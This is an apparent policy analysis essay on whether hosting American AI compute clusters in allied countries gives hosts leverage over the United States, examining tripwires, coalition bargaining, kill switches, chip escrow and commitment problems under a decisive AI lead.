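Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that even troops work this way, because deaths don't always create a demand for war. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in the autumn of 1941, killing 126 Americans, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Attacks on American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 eventually led to withdrawal. In a survey by Michael Tomz, if 20 Americans had already died, people disapproved more of a president who threatened an invader and then backed down, but another series of surveys found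 tripwire effects that were small, limited to certain situations or absent.

An attacker may also strike even if it expects anger, hoping to win before help arrives and leave the defender needing to fight a damaging war to reverse the result. Reiter and Poast point out that archives opened since Schelling wrote show no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin in the crises he had in mind, so the garrison there may have deterred nothing. They think larger forces work better because they can change the outcome of the fighting. In their account, a substantial American force kept North Korea from attacking the South in 1949, while the small one that remained in 1950 did not.

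Data centers are probably weaker tripwires than soldiers. They employ few people, and insurers or shareholders can absorb much of the financial loss. An attacker only has to stop the machines, not hold territory. The owner can also remove the tripwire by moving its customers' work elsewhere, as Amazon advised.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports these doubts. Iran attacked American data centers despite the risk of retaliation, so American ownership did not deter the attacks and may have attracted them. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reports that when American strikes resumed in July, the US military said they were meant to reduce Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping. American forces may have defended data centers as part of defending the Gulf, but there is little public evidence that the data centers changed what those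 forces did.

The war can't show whether an attack on a cluster would draw the United States into a fight, because the United States was already bombing Iran before Iran hit one. The order of events suggests that the theory had the danger backwards for the Gulf states. They had worried about being left alone in a war, but were instead attacked in one that Washington had helped to start. A clearer test would be an attack on an American cluster by a country at peace with the United States.

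## Would hosting clusters hold a coalition together?

Washington negotiated its Gulf chip deals with one government at a time. American companies could instead spread their clusters among a larger group of allies, so that the United States depended on several hosts at once and all of them depended on it.

Hosting American clusters could steady an alliance by giving allies bargaining power, which would make the United States more likely to share the benefits of AI with them. The sites would also add to the computing power of democracies in their competition with China. Hosting would make some broken promises easier to detect, too. A host that supplies a cluster's electricity knows when the machines are running at full power, and it could learn more if the agreement allowed inspections. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects similar transparency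 from a joint AI project. The partners would have to tell each other when a large training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, so no single government could easily hide one.

Hosts could watch only the sites on their own soil. If most American compute stayed at home, the US government could break a promise about how it trained or used AI by doing the work there. The government would also have little reason to put its most sensitive work abroad, because a host that could observe training closely could also spy on it. Hosts would therefore see little of the work they most wanted to monitor.

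Hosting can also cause trouble between a government and its voters. Pine Gap, a joint American and Australian intelligence base near Alice Springs, has been controversial in Australia even though it is in a remote desert. A large American data center in Sydney or Melbourne would be far more conspicuous, and many people in allied countries distrust the United States as a security partner. The host would also give up some control of the site, since its regulators might have no right to inspect the equipment. War on the Rocks describes American-backed data centers in the Gulf as taking over some of the signaling that military bases used to do. If so, they may attract the same objections.

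Pine Gap has stayed open for more than half a century despite controversy, so controversy doesn't have to end such an arrangement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a wider spread of sites to reduce opposition, because no country's citizens would feel they were carrying the whole burden. That seems plausible for complaints about electricity prices and land. Spreading out the sites would do less to reduce complaints about sovereignty, which Australians might have about an American cluster but Texans would not.

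### Carnegie's compute coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the fullest case for such an arrangement in their study for the Carnegie Endowment. They want the United States to lead a loose network of democracies, with no formal organization and no need to agree on every question about AI. The United States would gain building sites and electricity while its grid and local politics are slowing construction at home. It generates less electricity than China, but together with its main allies and India it generates more. The Gulf could not fill the gap alone, since its states together produced just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. In return, the allies would earn tax revenue and have a say in the rules for AI.

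Brookings is more cautious about the American side of this bargain. It warns that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which may not always fit American interests.

The Carnegie study presents the leverage that hosts gain as a reason for countries to join. It compares hosts to OPEC, arguing that even a single-digit share of world compute is enough to do harm. The comparison is weaker than it looks because an oil exporter can profit from cutting supply. Suppose a group of exporters sells 40 barrels out of every 100 and reduces this to 35. If the price rises by 20%, the group earns the equivalent of 42 barrels at the old price. It can also sell the oil it held back later.

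A host that shut down an American cluster would lose money, whereas an oil exporter might earn more by cutting output. Chip time that nobody uses today is lost, and the chips keep aging. Rental prices might rise elsewhere, but most of the gain would go to American companies, which own most of the remaining chips. If a host took 5% of the world's compute offline and rents rose by 10%, the remaining 95% would bring in more rent than the full supply had before. AI developers would pay the higher rents, and the American government might still worry about the lost capacity.

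Today's allied hosts also fall well short of the shares that the comparison assumes. The European Union had less than 5% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to the Carnegie study, and Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large AI clusters publicly known to be operating. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States in October 2025 and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. Its count must miss many chips, because Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is almost three times the paper's total for China. Even so, the six other G7 members would need to expand their compute several times over before any one of them mattered much to American supply.

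### Five hosts with 5% each

Suppose that American companies did expand, and now keep 75% of their compute at home and 5% in each of five allied countries. If one host shuts down its cluster, the companies lose 5% of their compute, and if all five do, they lose 25%.

If the companies had no spare machines, each host would have some leverage by itself. But if 8% of the machines at home are idle, they can replace 6% of the total, which is more than any one host can take away.

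| Hosts that shut down | Compute offline | Shortfall after using idle machines | Shortfall per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 15% | 9% | 3% |
| 4 | 20% | 14% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 19% | 3.8% |

Five hosts acting together can therefore do serious damage, but one acting alone can achieve nothing. If each percentage point of shortfall costs the United States $1 billion a year, the US would pay up to $19 billion to prevent a joint shutdown, or $3.8 billion per host.

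The United States could pay less by dealing with the hosts separately. If it offers one host $3.9 billion to stay out, that host does slightly better than it would in the group. The other four can then cause a shortfall of only 14%, worth $3.5 billion to each, so an offer of $3.6 billion wins over another. The next accepts $3.1 billion and the one after that $2.1 billion. The last host gets nothing, because the idle machines can replace its cluster. In total, the United States would pay $12.7 billion instead of $19 billion. Hosts that foresaw this might settle for even less, since each would be afraid of ending up last.

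In *Davos 2026*, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), described the same problem for middle powers in general. He said those that bargain alone with a dominant power "compete with each other to be the most accommodating." He proposed that they form different coalitions for different issues, such as buyers' clubs for critical minerals. A reader of the newsletter from Forethought, an AI research group, asked whether middle powers would stay together or drift into separate relationships with the United States if only some of them had much compute. In the example, spare capacity pushes them toward separate deals.

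### Rival hosts and the cost of a shutdown

Countries outside the group would weaken it further. Chatham House, a British think tank, lists cheap fossil fuel in the Gulf and cool climates in Sweden, Canada and Finland among the attractions countries can bargain with. It thinks energy could become the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, which would strengthen all of these countries against the United States. But they would be competing with each other. In the Carnegie study's model, a one-year delay in American projects would put the UAE, Finland, Canada and India ahead of the United States. When countries are so closely matched, a host that shuts down its cluster mainly creates an opening for another. India already offers data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday.

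The hosts would also have to bear the losses from their own shutdown. Suppose each loses $3 billion a year in taxes, jobs and local computing services, and the American companies take two years to replace the missing capacity, about as long as a typical American project takes. If the clusters never reopen, the United States loses $38 billion in those two years and nothing afterwards, while the hosts together lose $75 billion over five years. Washington would know that the hosts could win only if it gave in early.

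A short shutdown is more believable. Over three months, each host would lose $750 million, while the United States would lose almost $5 billion. Hosts could use a short shutdown to protest against a particular decision, but it probably would not persuade Washington to change a policy it considered vital to national security.

### The allies' hold on chipmaking

Some allies already have a stronger form of leverage because their companies make things the American AI industry can't do without. Chatham House advises middle powers to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain and cites ASML, the Dutch company that is the world's leading maker of machines that print circuits onto chips.

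This leverage takes longer to work than a shutdown but can do more damage. Suppose the United States plans to double its compute every year. If its allies stopped all deliveries of new chips, its compute would be 25% below plan after about five months, the same shortfall that all five hosts could cause by switching off their clusters. After two years it would be 75% below. Refusing to supply chipmaking machines would take longer still to have an effect, since chip factories could keep using the ones they had.

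Chipmaking leverage also depends less on unity. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines on its own, and no other country could quickly replace it as a supplier. However, an embargo would reduce ASML's sales and could hurt factories in Taiwan and South Korea before it hurt the United States. The East Asian suppliers also rely on American protection against China. Belfield therefore doubts that the allies could credibly threaten to build advanced AI without the United States, though he thinks the possibility might give them some influence.

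Countries would have more influence if they pooled what they had, as Judith Dada proposed in the Economist after the American order of June 2026 that cut off Anthropic's models. According to guywj's summary of the article in *The Future's Not Set*, the group would combine Dutch machines, Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Each is fragile alone, but together they might be enough to secure access to the best American models. No such coalition has existed yet, and one would be hard to build.

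Others would prefer the allies to depend less on American AI. Abecassis and colleagues want countries outside the United States and China to train frontier models together, relying as little as possible on compute that is foreign-owned or located outside the member countries, which would rule out most American clusters. They argue that pooling suits training because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow interviewed by Tom Reed, estimates that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the largest American technology companies will spend on computing in 2026. The project would give its members a better alternative to American supplies, but it would also leave both them and the United States with less to lose from a quarrel.

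### Kill switches on American soil

In Forethought's newsletter, Tom Davidson proposes that the allies promise to keep supplying chips and the United States promise to keep sharing its most advanced AI. In case Washington breaks its promise after gaining a large lead, he suggests that the allies demand kill switches on American data centers, so that they could destroy the machines if the United States withdrew access. He sees this as a late-stage measure, for when governments fully understand what is at stake.

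Kill switches would make the hostage much larger, because they could expose all of the compute rather than only the part hosted abroad, which is 25% in the five-host example. Their effect would depend heavily on how many allies had to agree before anyone could use them. The table assumes that each of five allies independently has a 2% chance per year of mistakenly wanting to use the switch.

| Who can trigger the switch | Chance of a mistaken shutdown per year | Allies the United States must win over to block it |
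|---|---|---|
| Any one ally | 9.6% | 5 |
| Any three allies | Less than 0.01% | 3 |
| Only all five together | Almost zero | 1 |

Requiring three allies to agree looks like a reasonable compromise, though the same false alarm might mislead several of them at once. Getting the United States to accept would be harder. A government that hesitates to put 5% of its compute within an ally's reach is unlikely to give that ally a way to destroy the rest. Davidson thinks the allies would need a credible alternative, and that the only one is to side with China, perhaps by selling it chips and chipmaking equipment. He admits that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable.

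Daniel Kokotajlo has a related plan for an agreement between the United States and China. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would either hold kill switches over the other's new data centers or build its own in a third country, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement broke down, either side could destroy the other's machines without attacking the other's homeland.

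An essay criticizing the *AI 2040* plan objects that it gives the two sides no way to settle a dispute before they start destroying each other's most valuable investments. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by the blogger Dave Friedman, argues that host governments would bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees, rather than just serve as convenient locations. Canada, for instance, could ask both Washington and Beijing for favors in exchange for leaving the Chinese machines alone.

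A reversible switch would partly answer the objection about disputes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that each bloc of states be able to disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding operating licences. The paper expects blocs to use this veto rarely. The veto is meant to help states that are behind persuade the leading states to slow down or share technology. A bloc could also let a small share of the licences lapse for a week as a warning, which it could not do with a device that destroys chips.

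### Withholding chips from members

The owner state can also use its control over chips to make coalition members follow the rules. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could import advanced chips only if it regulated advanced AI to an agreed standard. A new international agency would check compliance. Belfield recognizes that countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent the limits.

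In the five-host example, the United States would lose little by disciplining one host. It would lose some sales, but if the host shut down its cluster in response, idle machines at home could do the work. The host would lose its whole supply of new chips. This leverage is useful if the host has been passing chips to China, but Washington could also use it in a trade dispute. An independent agency would make that harder, because the other members could see whether the host had broken a rule. The Carnegie study also favors giving members better access to chips, and argues that such a system would last longer if the allies helped negotiate it.

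Belfield's proposal for developing AI goes further and involves almost no foreign hosting. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would train the most advanced models together in clusters in the United States, where American security agencies could protect them. Allies would contribute money, energy and parts of the chip supply chain. Washington would probably consult them and then make the final decisions. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter program, in which partners that paid more got more technology and earlier deliveries.

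Under this plan, the allies would have money at stake in the United States, but the United States would have no clusters at stake in allied countries. The allies could protect themselves only by leaving and withholding future contributions. That would be a serious threat while the project still needed new chips from Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. The threat would be much weaker from an ally that had contributed mainly money, because Washington would already have spent it.

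Hosting a cluster might not protect an ally's access to models either. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that in June 2026, customers who used Anthropic's models through the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the American order applied to the developer, not the platforms.

### When exposure unites or divides

Hosts can protect one another if they treat a broken promise to one as a broken promise to all. Suppose the United States could gain 40 by breaking its promise to one host, and each of the five clusters is worth 15 to it. It comes out ahead if only that host responds, since it loses 15, but not if all five respond, since it then loses 75. But if it breaks its promises to all five at once, it gains 200 and still loses only 75. Solidarity therefore protects hosts from being singled out, but not from a general cut-off like the one in June 2026. To deter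 that, each cluster would have to be worth at least 40 to the United States.

Hosts that Washington has not harmed would also lose by showing solidarity, since they would have to shut down working clusters for another host's sake. They are more likely to do so if they expect to be next. If Washington usually punishes only governments that broke the rules, the others have little reason to join in, and the coalition may be stable without any threat from them.

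An equal-treatment rule could stop Washington from buying off hosts one at a time. In the earlier example, Washington offered the first host $3.9 billion to leave the group. If it had to give all five hosts the same terms, the offer would cost $19.5 billion, more than the $19 billion it would lose in a joint shutdown. The Gulf agreements have no such rule, and the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia all received different terms, so each has reason to seek a better deal for itself.

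A split is more likely when some hosts have much more compute than others. A host with 15% of American compute could cause a shortfall of 9% by itself, so it would gain less from standing by hosts with 5% each. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi could put the UAE in that position. Old quarrels also make a split more likely. Saudi Arabia and the UAE blockaded Qatar from 2017 to 2021, and it seems very unlikely that any of the three would have switched off a profitable cluster then to defend another's supply of chips.

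Hosts that wanted an equal-treatment rule would probably have to organize before negotiating their own deals, perhaps inside Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group. Brookings suggests that middle powers could commit to buying AI products from one another, working within such groups when their interests match Washington's and outside them when they don't. The draft State Department letter that Reuters obtained in August suggests that Washington might treat a separate group of hosts as a rival to its own.

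## Would the exchange survive a large lead in AI?

Clusters on foreign soil can hold the United States to its promises only while it would lose more by breaking them than it would gain. This must remain true at every date after the agreement. If AI gave one state overwhelming power, that state might gain so much from breaking its promises that losing a few foreign data centers would hardly matter.

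Suppose the owner state could gain 40 by breaking its promise today, and that this gain doubles every year as its AI improves. Its companies have clusters worth 100 in the host state, and they add enough chips each year to raise that value by 25%. The host would certainly seize the clusters after a breach.

| Years from now | Owner's gain from a breach | Value of the clusters | Does the owner keep its promise? |
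|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | Yes |
| 1 | 80 | 125 | Yes |
| 2 | 160 | 156 | No |
| 3 | 320 | 195 | No |
| 4 | 640 | 244 | No |

Starting with clusters ten times as valuable would delay the failure by only five years, because the gain grows much faster than the hostage's value.

### Promises from a rising state

Wars destroy part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some settlement would always leave both better off. Many theorists think states fight anyway because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that states may also fight with full information, if one of them expects to become much stronger. The rising state would like to avoid war by promising the other a generous share of future benefits. But both know that it will be able to demand more once it is stronger, so the declining state has little reason to trust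 the promise and does better to use its strength while it still can.

Powell applies this reasoning to coups and civil wars as well as wars between states, and it also fits the seizure of a cluster. Suppose hosting will produce benefits worth 10 this year and, in today's money, 90 in all later years. By seizing the clusters now, the host could secure 35. The owner would get 45, and the conflict would destroy the other 20.

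If the owner expects no lead, it might be able to secure 50 of the later 90 whatever the host does. It can then credibly offer the host the other 40 plus this year's 10, which is more than the 35 the host would get by seizing the clusters, so the host has no reason to seize them. If the owner expects a lead that will let it secure 80 of the 90, it can credibly offer only 20, and the host seizes the clusters. Both would have preferred to continue the exchange on better terms for the host, but the owner could not credibly promise those terms.

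In Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the amount the rising state can secure grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two states would save by not fighting. In the example, the amount the owner can secure grows by 35, from 45 to 80, and the saving is 20. The speed of the change therefore matters as much as its size. If the owner gained the same 35 in two equal yearly steps, each step would be 17.5, less than the saving, and the owner could probably keep the host satisfied along the way.

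Peace can survive a larger shift in power if war would be very destructive. Powell's formula for patient states implies that if a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the declining state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to make attacking worthwhile. Seizing a data center destroys far less than a war between nuclear powers, so a host could seize one even if it feared too small a decline to start a war.

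### Power shifts and type shifts

Patell and Guest consider the extreme case, in which AI gives the United States a "decisive strategic advantage". It could then use every form of power to get its way indefinitely. Rivals that feared for their survival might attack to prevent this, so Washington would want to convince them beforehand that it would leave them alone.

A penalty that would hurt the United States today might hardly hurt it once it was dominant. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A damaged reputation is one example. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a dominant state might no longer need them. American voters might not punish their leaders either, especially if breaking a promise to an adversary seemed to benefit the country.

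The type-shift problem is that intentions can change. A new president may be more aggressive, and even the same president may want different things once domination is possible. Past conduct is weak evidence of future intentions because no official has ever held such power.

Spending a lot of money up front doesn't help with either problem. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival sees what the United States has done to reassure it and then decides whether to attack before the advantage arrives. Suppose each side would lose 20 in an attack. An aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid the attack. The aggressive government would spend up to 120, because avoiding the attack would also give it the chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore match any sum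 a restrained one would pay, so the rival couldn't tell from the payment which kind it faced.

A deposit that the United States would lose only if it broke its promise could restrain even an aggressive government, but the deposit would have to be worth at least 100, the full gain from domination. Patell and Guest derive this rule for both deposits and penalties such as a damaged reputation.

Their model also shows how much a possible change of government matters. If the rival would lose 200 by being dominated and 20 by attacking, it will attack when it puts the chance of domination above 10%. A rival that completely trusted the current president might still attack if it saw an 11% chance that someone more aggressive would be in office when the advantage arrived. A deposit worth more than 100 would restrain the successor too, unless the successor valued domination more highly. With a smaller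 deposit, the rival would have to rely partly on who governs in Washington.

### Chips in escrow

The deposit that Patell and Guest propose closely resembles hosted compute. The United States would keep many AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it had little control and use them remotely for training and inference. If the United States broke its promise, that jurisdiction could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest present the idea as speculative and think Washington would be very unlikely to accept it today.

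*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, proposes a similar idea. A third country or an international institution would control neutral data centers, and both sides would monitor them. These data centers would mainly run compliance tests without revealing either side's secrets. But if a state also kept some of its ordinary compute there, it could not leave the agreement without putting that compute at risk. The report suggests that states could increase this share gradually and in lockstep, reassuring each other as they go.

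Harack and colleagues expect the host of a neutral data center to gain little diplomatic or military power, and they add that spreading sites across several countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown. This is plausible for small sites that only run compliance tests, but less plausible for a site that serves as a deposit. Losing the deposit has to hurt its owner, and the ability to inflict that loss gives the host bargaining power.

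The report also suggests that either side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines to protect its secrets during an attack. Destroying the machines would also suit an escrow arrangement, because the holder could not gain working chips by falsely claiming a breach.

The first difficulty Patell and Guest raise is deciding when the deposit ends. If the United States got its assets back on a fixed date, or once its AI reached a certain level, it could wait until then and break its promise. Using chips as the deposit seems to avoid this problem, because the United States could go on using them while they stayed in escrow indefinitely. But chips age, so the United States could gradually release itself from the promise by no longer replacing them. The agreement would therefore have to treat a missed delivery as a breach.

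Another option is to return the deposit a set number of years after the United States reaches some level of AI. Rivals would then have a period of relative safety in which to negotiate a new international order or improve their own AI.

The right size for the deposit is harder to settle. A very large one may be politically impossible, but a small one won't restrain an aggressive government. Economic growth would also shrink the deposit relative to the economy. If the United States deposited assets worth 2% of its annual output and AI then made its economy grow by 30% a year, the same assets would be worth about 0.15% of annual output after ten years. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. Artifacts might keep their value, but it is hard to believe that a government would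 give up world domination to get them back.

A dominant state might also recover the deposit by force. The holder could reduce this danger by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed a breach, so that the United States would have to attack the holder and its main target at the same time. But destroying the chips would mean defying a superpower that had just attacked another country, and the holder might hesitate, as King Stephen did when he held William Marshal hostage.

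With an automatic mechanism, no one would need the courage to order a shutdown. Patell and Guest describe a device that would cut the power to important military data centers if it detected an American first strike. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. However, an adversary could shut down the data centers by faking evidence of a strike when the United States had not attacked.

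### Allies instead of rivals

Patell and Guest write about rivals that fear for their survival. Allied hosts mostly fear lesser harms, such as the United States keeping its best models for itself or charging much more for them. Washington would gain less from either than from dominating the world, so a hostage of realistic size might be enough to deter it.

Washington might even lose by cutting off its allies. In Forethought's newsletter, Davidson points out that AI needs factories, skilled workers and established suppliers to create economic value, and that most of these are outside the United States. If so, much of AI's economic benefit could arise in other countries, and American companies would want to keep selling there. Davidson suggests that allies use this interest to bargain, letting American developers build secure data centers on their soil in return for guaranteed access to the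 best models.

Other differences weaken an ally's position. An ally that depends on American troops or weapons can't easily seize American property and is unlikely to threaten war. It is also less impartial than an escrow agent, because the promise is meant to protect the ally itself, so the United States would have more reason to fear a false accusation.

Washington also values its allies partly because they help it compete with China, and a decisive American lead would reduce its need for that help. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* calls joining a superpower and hoping it wins the race the "Vassal's Wager". According to the paper, this strategy succeeds only if the superpower develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids an extremely destructive war with another major power. Even then, the superpower would have to keep its word, and its chips in the ally's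 territory would give it a reason to do so only if it still needed them.

As a backup, Davidson wants the allies to demand that American superintelligence be designed to refuse orders to crush them. A refusal that nobody could undo would work even if every hostage had become worthless. But Patell and Guest note that developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and that the guarantee would also have to cover every later system the AI helped to build. Davidson accepts that the allies would have to check whether any combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the one that refused, which he compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

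### Moving first

States have to agree to share power and resources before they know who will lead in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would have no reason to share. An early agreement still needs something to enforce it later, so the hostage has to be in place before the lead appears and remain valuable afterwards.

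An owner that expects a lead can make the hostage less valuable to itself in advance. It could bring its most important training home and use the foreign clusters only to answer ordinary customers' questions. The clusters might still be worth billions of dollars, but losing them would no longer endanger the lead. The host might not notice, since the site would have the same chips and could use about as much electricity. The owner could also leave altogether by not replacing its chips as they aged, which would take a few years but require no confrontation.

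An agreement could require the owner to keep a minimum share of its training in the host state, not just a minimum number of chips. Without such a rule, the host would have to guess what the owner was planning. Harack and colleagues think that within a few years states could verify rules about the work data centers do, if they made a serious effort to develop the tools.

A host that expects the owner to leave has reason to seize the chips first. In the earlier model of seizure, the patient host honored the agreement because it expected its income from hosting to last. If it sees more than about a 2% chance each year that the owner will take the chips home without warning, it does better to seize them now. If locks or a lack of customers reduced the value of the seized chips from two and a half years' deliveries to one year's, the host would tolerate an annual chance of up to about 15%. Locks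 would therefore make the exchange steadier by making early seizure less attractive, but they would also make the host's threat of seizure less believable.

The owner can anticipate this, so it has reason to leave before the host acts. If both knew exactly when the lead would arrive, the host would plan to seize the chips just before the owner left, and the owner would plan to leave just before that. If they kept reasoning backwards this way, they might never start the exchange.

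Powell finds that an advantage to attacking first can cause war the same way as any other shift in power. Suppose each of two states has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if the other does. If both are patient, no settlement is safe unless fighting would destroy more than about 17% of what is at stake.

Misunderstandings become more dangerous when both sides are watching for signs of a first move. An owner might bring a training run home because electricity has become cheaper there, and a nervous host might mistake this for the start of a withdrawal.

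The host could also try to satisfy the owner by letting it take some clusters home, but each cluster that left would make the owner's next demand harder to refuse. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which states bargain over sources of power, such as territory. The states never fight as long as each small concession shifts power only slightly. But Powell shows that they may fight if one concession shifts power sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. Compute could have the same effect if a little more of it let the owner train a model that could take over most AI research. Davidson expects the allies' influence to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, so he advises them to press their demands constantly instead of waiting for a crisis.

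### When the lead depends on chips abroad

Clusters abroad could still bind a leading state if it needed them to stay ahead. If it then broke its promise, it would lose the lead that made doing so attractive. The table shows how much of its compute the United States would need to keep abroad for a seizure to bring it down to its nearest rival's level. It also shows how long the United States would take to recover the loss if its remaining compute doubled every year.

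| American compute compared with the nearest rival's | Share abroad that would erase the lead | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 20% | 4 months |
| 2 times | 50% | 1 year |
| 4 times | 75% | 2 years |
| 8 times | 88% | 3 years |

A narrow lead is thus much easier to secure with a hostage than a wide one, and the current American lead in compute is wide. If every host seized its American clusters on the same day, taking roughly 9% of the world's AI compute, the United States would still have about seven times as much compute as China and would need only about two months to recover. If the hosts gave all the seized chips to China, the United States would still have almost four times as much.

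The United States would have to move most of its AI compute abroad to change this, and a government that expected a decisive lead would be especially unwilling to do so. Operating licences that each side could withhold from the other, like those proposed for blocs of states, would let each side disrupt the other's chips without either having to move them. Harack and colleagues compare this mutual vulnerability to nuclear deterrence but expect the politics to be difficult, because each state would have some arbitrary control over the other's machines.

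Patell and Guest point out that a state could use technologies that AI helped invent without relying on the AI itself. If a new weapon already worked, seizing the chips used to design it would come too late. Clusters abroad are a better hostage when the lead depends on running huge numbers of AI systems every day, because the owner would feel their loss immediately.

### Uncertain and temporary leads

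Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether AI will give any country a decisive advantage. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept, which would be technically difficult. A rival may also doubt that the United States is on track to gain such an advantage, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival.

These doubts reduce how much reassurance the rival needs. Suppose it puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50%, the chance that the United States would then get one at 60%, and the chance that the United States would use it to dominate the rival at 50%. The overall chance of domination is 15%. In the earlier example, the rival attacks if this chance is above 10%. An assurance that lowered only the last figure, from 50% to 30%, would bring the overall chance down to 9% and prevent the attack.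 A deposit worth 60 might do this, because it would stop a government that valued domination at 50, though not one that valued it at 100.

The lead might also be temporary. If rivals expect to catch up, or to gain some other advantage, an American promise only has to hold until then. At the growth rates in the first table, clusters worth 100 would hold the owner to its promise for nearly two years, because breaking it sooner would lose the owner more than it gained. That would help little against a permanent lead, but it could be enough for one as brief as the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic predicted for its Mythos Preview model.
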